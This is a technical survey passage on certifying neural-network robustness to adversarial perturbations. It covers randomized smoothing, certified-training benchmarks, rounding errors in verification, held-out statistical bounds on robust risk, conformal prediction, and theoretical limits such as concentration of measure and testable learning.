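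The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Even if f mislabels a point at distance 0.01 from x, the certificate is still correct as long as f labels enough of the noisy inputs as A. A developer who certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer classifies many noisy copies of x and calculates a lower confidence bound on p. If 1,000 copies all receive the label A, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. A radius of 3 would require about seven billion copies that all agree. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that an unlucky draw of noise puts the bound above p, so among 10,000 certificates up to ten may be wrong on average. To use g, the developer must also estimate its majority label by sampling.

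Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness with random noise may take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension n. Their calculation applies when the length of the noise is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. In randomized smoothing, the standard deviation σ of the noise stays fixed as n grows, so the length of the noise grows like σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise is about 28 long, which is 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. This noise crosses a flat boundary at distance 1.16 about 1% of the time, whatever n is. The number of samples needed therefore doesn't grow exponentially, but the base classifier must recognise extremely noisy images.

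That requirement is hard to meet. When Sutton and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes from cars with noise of about this strength (up to 32 in length), its accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 96.45% to 84.55%. Attacks still succeeded on 71.08% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 86.88% without the noise. They attacked the trained network directly, without the majority vote, so these results do not measure the robustness of a smoothed classifier.

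### How much current networks can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. It is a lower bound on the share of test inputs at which the network is both correct and stable. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, because every successful attack rules out one input. In the MNIST example of Maleki and colleagues, the two verifiers together certified 36% of the digits and the upper bound was 48%, so 12% remained undecided.

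Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with earlier methods, mostly using results from a shared benchmark. Each cell of this table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, both in percent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ρ = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ρ = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ρ = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training alone | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
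| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its label probabilities. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art for ReLU networks, but in each column of the table it leads the best earlier ReLU method by less than half a percentage point. When both methods were run with AD-CERT's settings, AD-CERT led CC-DIST by 5.40 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-DIST scored almost five points below its published result in that comparison, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

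Mixing the losses has helped much more at small radii than at large ones. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies nine points more than interval training alone. At 8/255, the difference is about half a point, and SortNet still certifies more than every ReLU network in the table, although it misclassifies 45% of the unaltered photographs.

A better verifier would hardly help the AD-CERT network at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack is 36.69%, so its certified accuracy is at most 0.85 points below its true robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 53.69%, and the 17-point gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack consists of images that attacks made it misclassify. Its teacher had a clean accuracy of 73.55% and an accuracy under attack of 41.99%, so making the network easy to certify lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5.

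The gap is much smaller on the simpler MNIST digits. AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of test images for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and 93.98% for changes of up to 0.3, with clean accuracy of about 99% in both cases.

For full-size ImageNet photographs, Sutton cites the 2019 result of Cohen and colleagues, who used smoothing to certify 49% of images against perturbations of Euclidean length below 0.5. This early milestone is no longer the record, and it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table because the perturbation sets differ. Within this limit, a perturbation can change one pixel value by up to 127/255, or all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input equally by up to about 0.33/255 each, a third of a brightness step.

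### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

A verifier usually treats the network as a function of real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, so its output may differ from that of the verified function.

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Above 16,777,216, which is 2^24, it can no longer represent every whole number. Consider a network with the margin

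relu(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.25, for x from 0.5 to 1.

In exact arithmetic this equals x − 0.25, so the margin is at least 0.25 and a certificate is justified. In the 32-bit format, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in this range. A computer that evaluates the expression from left to right therefore gets a margin of −0.25 and outputs the other label.

The order of the operations can also change the result. If the computer combines the two constants first, rounding removes the 0.25 and the final margin is 0. Two processors that add the terms in different orders can therefore give different answers for the same network and input.

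The example needs an enormous constant. With ordinary weights, each operation in the 32-bit format has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10^(−8), which is harmless if the certified margin is well above the accumulated error. Rounding is most dangerous when the certified margin is barely above zero or when someone designed the network to exploit rounding errors.

The verifier's own calculations have the same weakness, since rounding a lower bound up may turn a small negative number into a positive one. To avoid this, a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed network as well, it must add a bound on that network's rounding error for the number format and order of operations in use. If the developer later compresses the weights to 8 bits, the certificate does not apply to the compressed network, which must be verified separately.

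## From certified test inputs to future inputs

Certificates for a test set do not cover images that users submit later. For a single trained network, a short statistical argument gives an upper bound on how often the network will fail on those images.

### A bound for one fixed network

After fixing a network h and a radius ρ, we draw m labelled inputs from D that were not used in training. The network passes the check at x if it classifies x correctly and a verifier certifies that its output is constant throughout U(x). Every allowed version of x then receives the correct label y, so x does not count towards the robust risk. If p is the probability that the network fails the check at a random input from D, the robust risk is at most p.

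The inputs are independent, so all m of them pass with probability (1 − p)^m. For any r below p, this is less than (1 − r)^m. Choosing r so that (1 − r)^m = δ gives

r = 1 − δ^(1/m) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m.

A network whose robust risk is above ln(1/δ)/m has less than a δ chance of passing the check on all m inputs. If all m inputs pass, the developer can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that the robust risk is at most ln(1/δ)/m. At 95% confidence, this bound is about 3/m, or 0.3% for 1,000 inputs. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives this formula as the error-free case of a more general binomial bound.

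The bound holds for every distribution and does not depend on the input dimension, the number of weights or the VC dimension. Fifty-nine inputs are enough to show that the robust risk is at most 5%, if all of them pass. The bagging theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri needed 1.2 billion training examples for the same 5% bound when d is a million. The held-out bound needs far fewer because the developer fixed the network before drawing the inputs. But it only assesses a network that somebody has already found, and it doesn't guarantee that any network will pass.

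If the developer counts an input as passed whenever an attack fails, the bound applies only to that attack's success rate. Randomized smoothing works almost as well as an exact proof, because if it wrongly certifies an unstable input at most 0.1% of the time, the bound grows by a factor of just 1/0.999.

### When some inputs fail the check

Few networks pass everywhere. If j of the m inputs fail, the upper bound is the largest r for which j or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ:

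P[Binomial(m, r) ≤ j] ≥ δ.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934, which *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses for calibration. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) restates it as a theorem by Langford that holds for any distribution and any single classifier. With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.30% for no failures, 0.47% for one, 1.05% for five and 1.69% for ten. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not tighten when failures are rare, gives 3.9% even when there are none.

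AD-CERT, the certified training method described earlier, left 1.47% of the MNIST test digits misclassified or uncertified at ρ = 0.1. If the 10,000 test digits count as fresh inputs, the trained network's robust risk is at most about 1.7%. For the CIFAR-10 network at ρ = 8/255, the same calculation gives a bound of about 65%, which is just as reliable but too high to show that the network is robust.

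### A network that passes every check

The remaining part of the cube theorem may seem to contradict all this. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) take the stable network, whose boundary is a cube slightly larger than the one with the label-1 inputs at its vertices. They then move k of the 2^n vertices outwards onto that boundary. The network still classifies every input correctly, but arbitrarily small perturbations change its output at the k moved vertices.

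Each vertex has probability 1/2^(n+1), because the label-1 inputs make up half of the data. A future input is therefore unstable with probability k/2^(n+1), and the network is stable on an entire sample of m inputs with probability

(1 − k/2^(n+1))^m.

If n = 20, k = 1,024 and m = 1,000, about one future input in 2,048 (0.05%) is unstable, but the network has a 61% chance of passing on all 1,000 test inputs.

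After a clean pass, the held-out bound is 0.3%. This bound is correct because the true rate is about a sixth of that. Making the bound false would require moving about 6,300 vertices, which would reduce the chance of a clean pass to below 5%.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that the certificate remains valid for future samples. They are right if this means every future input, because a sample that misses the moved vertices gives no information about them. But the claim is too strong if it is about the failure rate, because the sample limits how common failures can be.

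They also recommend certifying data sets that are exponentially large in n. That many inputs are necessary only to find failures as rare as a single vertex. With k = 1 and n = 20, a 95% chance of drawing the unstable vertex takes about 6.3 million inputs. Each further coordinate doubles that number but also halves the probability that a user encounters the vertex. For a fixed target failure rate such as 0.3%, 1,000 inputs are enough in any dimension.

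The sample in the theorem includes the training data, which is fine there because the construction fixes the network before the sample is drawn. For a trained network, only the held-out inputs count as evidence about future inputs.

### The price of rare failures

Safety engineering works with probabilities, such as a tolerable hazard rate, as Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*. It does not require proof that nothing will ever go wrong. Kaindl and Kramer propose using an error bound for the classifier in the hazard analysis of the whole system. The bounds they had in mind depend on the network's complexity and, as they acknowledge, were still orders of magnitude from the measured error. A bound computed from held-out data could be used in the same way and is much tighter.

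The checks require a lot of computation when the tolerable failure rate is very low. A bound of one in a billion takes about three billion inputs, all of which must pass. If the verifier needs one second for each, the checks take 95 years on one machine. If one input fails, the number required rises to about 4.7 billion.

Better statistical methods would not reduce the number of checks needed if each check yields only a pass or a failure. A network that fails on one input in a billion has a 37% chance of passing a billion checks, so passing them all cannot rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence.

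Verifying each input as it arrives avoids the problem for stability, though not for correctness. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate. The system uses the network's answer if the verifier issues a certificate and abstains otherwise. An adversary may already have altered the input, but if the original is within ρ of it, the certificate covers the original too, so the network gives both the same label. In the cube example, the system would abstain on about one unaltered input in 2,048. The system must verify every input that users submit, which may take minutes per input with a complete verifier.

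### What voids the bound

The derivation assumed that the network was fixed before the test inputs were drawn, and that they were drawn independently from the distribution the network will face in use. Ordinary development practice can break each of these assumptions.

Suppose five of 1,000 test inputs fail. The developer adds them to the training data, trains again and repeats the test on the same 1,000 inputs. All of them may now pass, but the new network depends on those inputs, so the 0.3% bound no longer follows and the developer needs a fresh test set. Retraining without the failed inputs also produces a new network, and the old test results don't apply to it.

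Choosing among many networks causes a similar problem. A network with a robust risk of 0.5% has only a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 checks. If a developer tests 100 such networks and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. Reporting only that network, with a bound of 0.3%, would be wrong.

The developer can correct for this by counting all the candidates, which increases the bound only modestly. If N networks are fixed before the test, dividing δ equally among them gives a bound of ln(N/δ)/m for every network that passes without a failure. With 100 networks, the bound is 0.76%, compared with 0.30% for a single network. Alternatively, the developer can choose a network using one set of inputs and test it on another.

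The inputs must also be independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one video may amount to only a few distinct scenes. And the inputs must come from the same distribution as future inputs. Kaindl and Kramer, for example, suggest separate models or distributions for a Californian highway and an old Italian city. Their procedure repeats training with additional data, including edge cases, until the error bound is low enough. They warn that this may break the assumption that training and test data share a distribution.

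Finally, the developer must fix the radius in advance, because someone who picks it after seeing the results could choose one that makes a preferred network look better. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025), one network was robust at a radius of 0.012 on all the correctly classified MNIST training images that were checked, and another on 93% of them. At 0.04, the first network was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

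*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that allows for this choice. For each sample input, the method records the distance to the nearest input with a different label and the network's confidence in its prediction. Each input becomes a point in a plane, however many pixels it has. For a radius ρ and a confidence threshold κ, the failures are the points with a distance below ρ and a confidence of at least κ, so each failure region is a quarter-plane. The family of these quarter-planes has VC dimension 2, so a modest sample is likely to contain a point in every failure region whose probability is at least ε.

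If the sample contains no failure for some pair (ρ, κ), the probability of that kind of failure is below ε. The guarantee covers all radii, and all thresholds that enough of the sample inputs reach. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence overall, the formula of Blohm and colleagues gives a sample size of about 6,500, compared with 299 for one pair fixed in advance. If at least a fifth of all inputs reach the threshold, fewer than 5% of the inputs that reach it are unstable within ρ. Although the paper's title uses the word "global", the guarantee still bounds a failure rate over inputs from D. It also covers only stability, so a confident wrong answer does not count as a failure.

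### One network or a training method

Researchers usually want to know whether a training method works, and testing one network gives little evidence of that. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

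The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the networks were certified on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. Part of this variation could come from how hard each network is to verify.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in them was 9.85 points, and none reported confidence intervals. The comparison is a fair warning, but it is limited because Le and Cao's ten networks had ordinary training, which does not aim at certified robustness, and varied most at a radius where about half of the images fail. Methods such as AD-CERT may vary less, but a lead of half a point is hard to interpret until someone repeats the runs.

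On a second task, recognising frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii and 11.8 at the sixth. With 100 images, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 5 points among networks with identical true rates, so most of the five smaller figures may be largely noise.

Le and Cao call it unsound for a developer to keep only the best of the ten networks, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. They compared the networks' results on the first 50 images with those on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST but between 0.311 and 0.834 for the Mars images. For MNIST, the best network on one half was therefore likely to do well on the other. A developer can legitimately select the best network if the bound is then computed on a fresh test set, but the result describes that network and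 not the training method.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, prove how much harder it is to test the method. They define an algorithm's risk as the average risk of the networks it produces from random training sets of size t. A test uses N examples to decide whether this risk is below a threshold τ. It can run the algorithm any number of times, on real or synthetic data, but cannot inspect the code. For every algorithm and distribution with a risk of at least τ, the probability that the test wrongly reports a risk below τ must be at most α.

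The difficulty is clear from a hypothetical algorithm that works perfectly unless its training set contains a certain rare kind of example, in which case its network gets everything wrong. If a share τ of all training sets of t examples contain the rare kind, the algorithm's risk is at least τ. One such set lacks it with probability 1 − τ, so all N available examples lack it with probability (1 − τ)^(N/t). When they do, the algorithm looks perfect in every run. Because there are infinitely many possible examples, invented data is also unlikely to include the rare kind by chance.

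A test that recognises a truly perfect algorithm with probability β will therefore approve this bad one with probability at least β(1 − τ)^(N/t). Since that must not exceed α,

β ≤ α/(1 − τ)^(N/t).

Luo and Barber prove a more general limit, which takes nearly this form for an algorithm that makes no errors. In their example, the two labels are equally common, the test checks only whether the algorithm beats guessing, and N is t + 1. The limit is then about 2α, so at α = 5% even a perfect algorithm passes any such test at most about 10% of the time. However, the risk of one network trained on t examples is easy to measure if the remaining N − t examples are numerous enough.

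For τ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, a reliable test needs about 59 times as many examples as one training run, or about three million if each training set has 50,000 images. A simple test comes close to this limit. It splits the data into batches, trains on all but one example of each batch and tests on the one left out. It therefore uses 59 training sets, each with its own test input, in place of the 59 held-out inputs in the earlier calculation. These theorems concern ordinary risk, but the same limit applies to any general test for robust risk, because such a test must also handle U(x) = {x}, where robust risk equals ordinary risk.

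Luo and Barber show that it rarely helps to assume the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training example hardly changes the loss on a new input. For t = 50,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, the same limit applies even if the test only has to be valid for algorithms whose loss changes by at most 0.00004 on average. The limit disappears only when the algorithm is so stable that nearly all training sets lead to networks with the same risk. In the seed experiment, the networks differed widely even with identical training data, which suggests that certified robustness can be far less stable than this.

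### How the safe radius varies between inputs

Bosman and colleagues tested 12 ordinary MNIST networks on about 100 training and 100 test images each. For each image, they searched for the largest radius at which a complete verifier could prove that the label stays correct, rather than recording only a pass or a failure. They tried radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. With two verification runs in parallel, the search took almost two hours per training image on average.

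They found no statistically significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and suggest that the training images are sufficient for assessing a network's robustness. The samples are too small to support that. With about 96 correctly classified images in each group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used detects a difference only if the shares of training and test images below some radius differ by roughly 20 percentage points. In the experiments discussed earlier, Schmidt and colleagues found a large gap between training and test robustness for some networks.

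For 11 of the 12 networks, the measured radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Knowing the distribution would allow researchers to estimate how often rare failures occur from a small sample instead of billions of checks. But the estimate would depend on the extreme end of the distribution, where 100 images provide almost no evidence, and it would no longer be distribution-free. In further experiments, most of the adversarially trained networks did not follow a log-normal distribution.

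Which images were fragile also varied between networks. Across pairs of networks, the average rank correlation of the radii was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, so the images that are fragile for one network are a poor predictor of those that are fragile for another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives another distribution-free guarantee for a fixed network. The network outputs a set of possible labels for each input, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the correct label with a chosen probability.

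With 999 held-out calibration examples and a target of 95%, the developer scores each example by 1 minus the probability that the network gives to its correct label, so a high score indicates a poor prediction. The 950th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so that label is in the set with probability at least 95%.

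This probability is an average over both the calibration sets and the new inputs, so some calibration sets can leave the network with an error rate above the target. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) describes a stricter version, equivalent to a 2012 method by Vovk, which limits the chance of drawing such a calibration set to δ. The stricter version uses the binomial bound for held-out inputs. With 1,000 calibration examples, an error target of 5% and δ = 0.05, it allows 38 calibration errors, whereas the average guarantee allows 49.

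The ranking argument fails when an adversary alters the input, because the altered input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. Robust variants therefore calibrate against the worst case in U(x). These methods require so much computation because finding that worst case is a certification problem.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing the certificate with a simple rule, such as accepting an answer when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They calibrate the rule to limit false approvals, in which it accepts an altered input even though the alteration changed the network's label. In one version, they measure the false-approval rate on noisy copies of the calibration inputs and use the smoothing bound to cover perturbations. If the rate under noise is a, a perturbation of length r can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/σ). For r = 0.14 and σ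 = 0.5, guaranteeing a false-approval rate of at most 5% under perturbation requires a rate of at most about 2.7% under noise.

On ImageNet with these values, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of the images using 2,000 evaluations of the network per image. The faster rule approved 56.11% using 51 evaluations per image, 50 of them to determine the label. Running the full certification whenever the rule rejected an image raised the share to 72.35% and used 829 evaluations per image.

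The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the rule approves 56% of the inputs it receives, up to 9% of its approvals may be wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold separately for each input, class or subpopulation. For example, all the errors could fall on patients with one rare condition.

More calibration data of the usual kind would not turn this into a guarantee for one particular scan. Suppose a method had to include the correct label with probability 95% at a given scan x, whatever the distribution. This would still have to hold if the correct label were reversed in a small region around x that has a probability of one in a million. A calibration set of 1,000 examples contains nothing from that region 99.9% of the time, and then it gives no information about which label is correct there. To meet the requirement in both cases, the method would have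 to include both labels at x about 90% of the time.

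## What assumptions about the data make possible

A guarantee for every distribution must also cover distributions that no camera or scanner would produce. Bastounis and colleagues conclude from the cube theorem that statistical learning theory needs "more appropriate models of reality". They do not propose a model, so the value of their advice depends on which assumption replaces "every distribution" and whether anyone can check it.

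Well-separated categories do not ensure that ERM returns a stable network. The data in the cube theorem have such categories, and ERM may still return the unstable network. Other assumptions help more, such as a log-Lipschitz distribution, under which conjunctions can be learned robustly from random examples.

### Two Gaussian clouds

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple data model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of its n coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length √n, and σ grows in proportion to n^(1/4).

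For example, suppose every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1 and σ² = 0.4√n. With n = 10,000, σ is about 6.3, so a single coordinate carries very little information about the label. The learner averages y_i·x_i over its sample to get w, then predicts the sign of w·x, the sum of the products w_j·x_j.

One training example is enough for a low ordinary risk. On a new input with label +1, w·x averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 4,050, so it has the wrong sign about 0.7% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example gives an error of at most 1% with high probability if σ is at most a suitable constant times n^(1/4).

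If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to ρ = 0.25, the best attack moves every coordinate by that amount against the sign of its weight. This lowers w·x by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, the weights are mostly noise and their absolute values add up to about 51,000, so the attack lowers w·x by about 12,800. That is more than the average value of w·x, and the robust risk is about 75%. A learner that knew θ would have weights whose absolute values add up to only 10,000, and its robust risk would be practically zero.

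Averaging over m examples divides the noise in the weights by √m. The signal outweighs the attack once m exceeds roughly (2/π)ρ²σ², a threshold that grows like √n because σ² does. For a robust risk of 1%, the averaging rule needs about 6 examples at n = 10,000, 26 at n = 1,000,000 and 190 at n = 100 million. One example is enough for the ordinary risk in all three cases.

No other learner can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if θ is itself a random Gaussian vector and m is below a constant times ρ²√n/log n, every learner has an expected robust risk of at least (1 − 1/n)/2, about the same as ignoring the input. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ has no coordinate larger than ρ. The adversary can subtract this estimate from inputs with label +1 and add it to inputs with label −1. Given the sample, the altered inputs then have the same distribution for both labels,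 so no learner can infer the label from them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar gap for a wider family of Gaussian models.

The gap depends on details of the data. In a second model, every coordinate of the input is 1 or −1 and matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for a low ordinary risk, and linear classifiers need many more for a low robust risk. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this helps explain why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. A developer can check whether a dataset has this property by looking at its pixel values.

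### Why a gap can coexist with equal worst cases

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the distribution-free setting, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. They note the contrast with the Gaussian result, but the two results are consistent because their theorem compares the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest one for robust learning.

The linear rules in the Gaussian example have VC dimension n. At n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case sample size is on the order of 100 million for both standard and robust learning, ignoring constants. The two Gaussian clouds require only 1 example for standard learning and 26 for robust learning. Robustness can therefore multiply the sample size many times on an easier distribution even when the two worst cases are equal.

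### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

The additional examples do not need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) analyses self-training, in which a classifier trained on the labelled examples assigns labels to unlabelled inputs, and a second classifier learns from the result.

In the example with n = 10,000, the classifier trained on one labelled input mislabels about 0.7% of the unlabelled inputs. Each wrong label reverses the sign of the signal, so the new average is about 0.986θ plus noise that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that one labelled input and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to √n are enough in this model.

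The unlabelled inputs should be relevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues find that if only a fraction α of them contains any signal, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs. With α = 0.1, it needs ten times as many relevant inputs and therefore a hundred times as many inputs in total.

They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones. At ρ = 8/255, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. On photographs of house numbers, using the true labels instead of the assigned ones added at most one percentage point.

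Photographs do not follow the two-Gaussian model, but that assumption only motivated the training method. The developer can still certify the finished network on fresh inputs, and the resulting bound on its robust risk holds whether or not the assumption is true.

### When assumptions make robustness impossible

Some assumptions rule out robustness. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n = 784 dimensions. Nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so the points within 0.1 of one hemisphere cover at least 98.7% of the surface. By an isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere grows the least of all regions covering half the surface when all points within a given distance are added. Every region that covers half the surface is therefore within 0.1 of at least 98.7% of all points on the sphere.

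Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use this fact, known as concentration of measure, to show that small error regions are also close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a region E that covers 1% of the sphere, and let S be the points farther than 0.103 from E. If S covered half the sphere, more than 99% of all points would be within 0.103 of S, including some in E, which contradicts the definition of S. So S covers less than half the sphere, and the points within 0.103 of E cover more than half. By the same fact, the points within 0.206 of E cover at least 99% of the sphere. Two random points are typically about 1.57 apart along the surface, so 0.206 is a small change.

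The argument applies to many other distributions. If an input has 10,000 independent coordinates of any kind, changing at most 304 of them can raise a 1% risk to 99%. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, for Gaussian inputs, half-spaces are the regions of a given probability that grow least when expanded by a given distance. An error region with probability 1% is therefore within 2.33σ of at least half the inputs, however many coordinates they have. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to image networks with random weights.

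This argument uses the exact-in-the-ball definition, so it does not apply to a classifier that is always right. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) concludes that a defence is possible but requires much better ordinary accuracy. On the 784-dimensional sphere, keeping half the inputs safe from changes of 0.2 requires an ordinary risk below about one in ten million.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a related result that needs no initial error, because it uses the constant-in-the-ball definition. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the inputs fill a cube. Take a label that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of the inputs with that label, where the uniform density is 1. The share of these inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either as they are or after a change of Euclidean length at most ρ, is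 at least

1 − U·e^(−2πρ²)/(2πρ).

If the inputs are spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and for ρ = 1 the share is at least 99.94%. In an image with 150,528 values, a change of length 1 spread evenly changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. However, the two labels in this example meet at a boundary, so the change may also alter the correct label.

The formula gives no information when U is large enough. It also gives none for limits such as 8/255 on each pixel, where the lower bound on the share is negative. Applying it to photographs would require knowing how densely they are packed.

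### Data that occupy very little space

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reply that natural images may occupy only a tiny part of the cube. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the inputs with at least one label are concentrated in this way. For inputs scaled to length at most 1 and changes of Euclidean length ρ, nearly all inputs with that label must lie in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nρ) times the volume of the region to which the classifier assigns that label.

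An input is safe only if it is more than ρ from the boundary of its region. Removing an outer layer of thickness ρ from a ball of radius 1 leaves a fraction (1 − ρ)^n of its volume, and the Brunn–Minkowski theorem extends this bound to regions of any shape. For CIFAR-10 images and ρ = 0.01, the remaining fraction is at most about 5 × 10^(−14).

Both labels might occupy the same small set, so small volume alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. A robust classifier exists if each label has its own set containing nearly all of its inputs, and few inputs lie within 2ρ of another label's set. This classifier assigns each label to all points within ρ of that label's set, except those within ρ of more than one set.

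Pal and colleagues also construct such data on the sphere. Inputs with label 1 lie within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with all distances from P equally likely, and inputs with label 2 are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of label 1 grows without limit near P, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. Pal and colleagues separate the labels with a flat cut at distance 0.1 from P. In high dimensions, moving the cut to 0.11 makes the robust risk practically zero for changes to the input shorter than 0.01.

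The condition is difficult to check for photographs because 50,000 images are far too few to measure volumes in 3,072 dimensions. Pal and colleagues infer indirectly, from the robustness of human vision, that natural images may meet the condition. Their theorem also gives no general method for finding the robust classifier.

### Testing the assumption before trusting the learner

The standard example of how an assumption about the data can help is agnostic learning of linear classifiers, which is computationally intractable for arbitrary distributions but efficient when the inputs are Gaussian. *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) points out that nobody knows whether the learner reached its claimed error unless the inputs meet the assumption. Sometimes a program can test on the sample whether an assumption is good enough for its purpose.

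Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed testable learning as a remedy in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). A tester examines the sample and accepts or rejects it, and two conditions must hold:

- If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.
- For every distribution that the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner meets the agnostic target with probability at least 1 − δ.

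The second condition holds for every distribution, so the guarantee no longer depends on an unchecked assumption. If the data is unsuitable, the learner may produce no classifier, but it will rarely produce a bad one that the tester accepts.

No tester can confirm that a distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation distance. Someone could draw an enormous list of points from a Gaussian and then sample only from that list. The resulting distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible, because all its probability lies on finitely many points, but no sample of realistic size would reveal this. Testable learning avoids the problem because the tester only has to check the properties that the learner's proof uses. For linear classifiers, it can compare averages of products of a few coordinates with their Gaussian values. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan gave a tester and learner for this case that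 run in time polynomial in n for any fixed ε.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) extends the definition to learners that can query the labels of chosen inputs. These guarantees bound the ordinary risk, so they do not cover perturbed inputs. They also hold only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

### Testing for a change of distribution

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), introduced by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan in 2024, drops the last requirement. For example, a hospital with a new scanner would give the learner its old labelled images and a batch of unlabelled new ones. The learner must either output a classifier with low error on the new images or reject the whole batch. It must usually accept the batch if the old and new images come from the same distribution.

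*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) cites efficient TDS learners for linear classifiers. These learners require a well-behaved training distribution, such as the uniform distribution over bit strings, but the new distribution can be anything. The correct labels must still follow nearly the same rule in both distributions, because the learner cannot detect a change in the rule from unlabelled examples.

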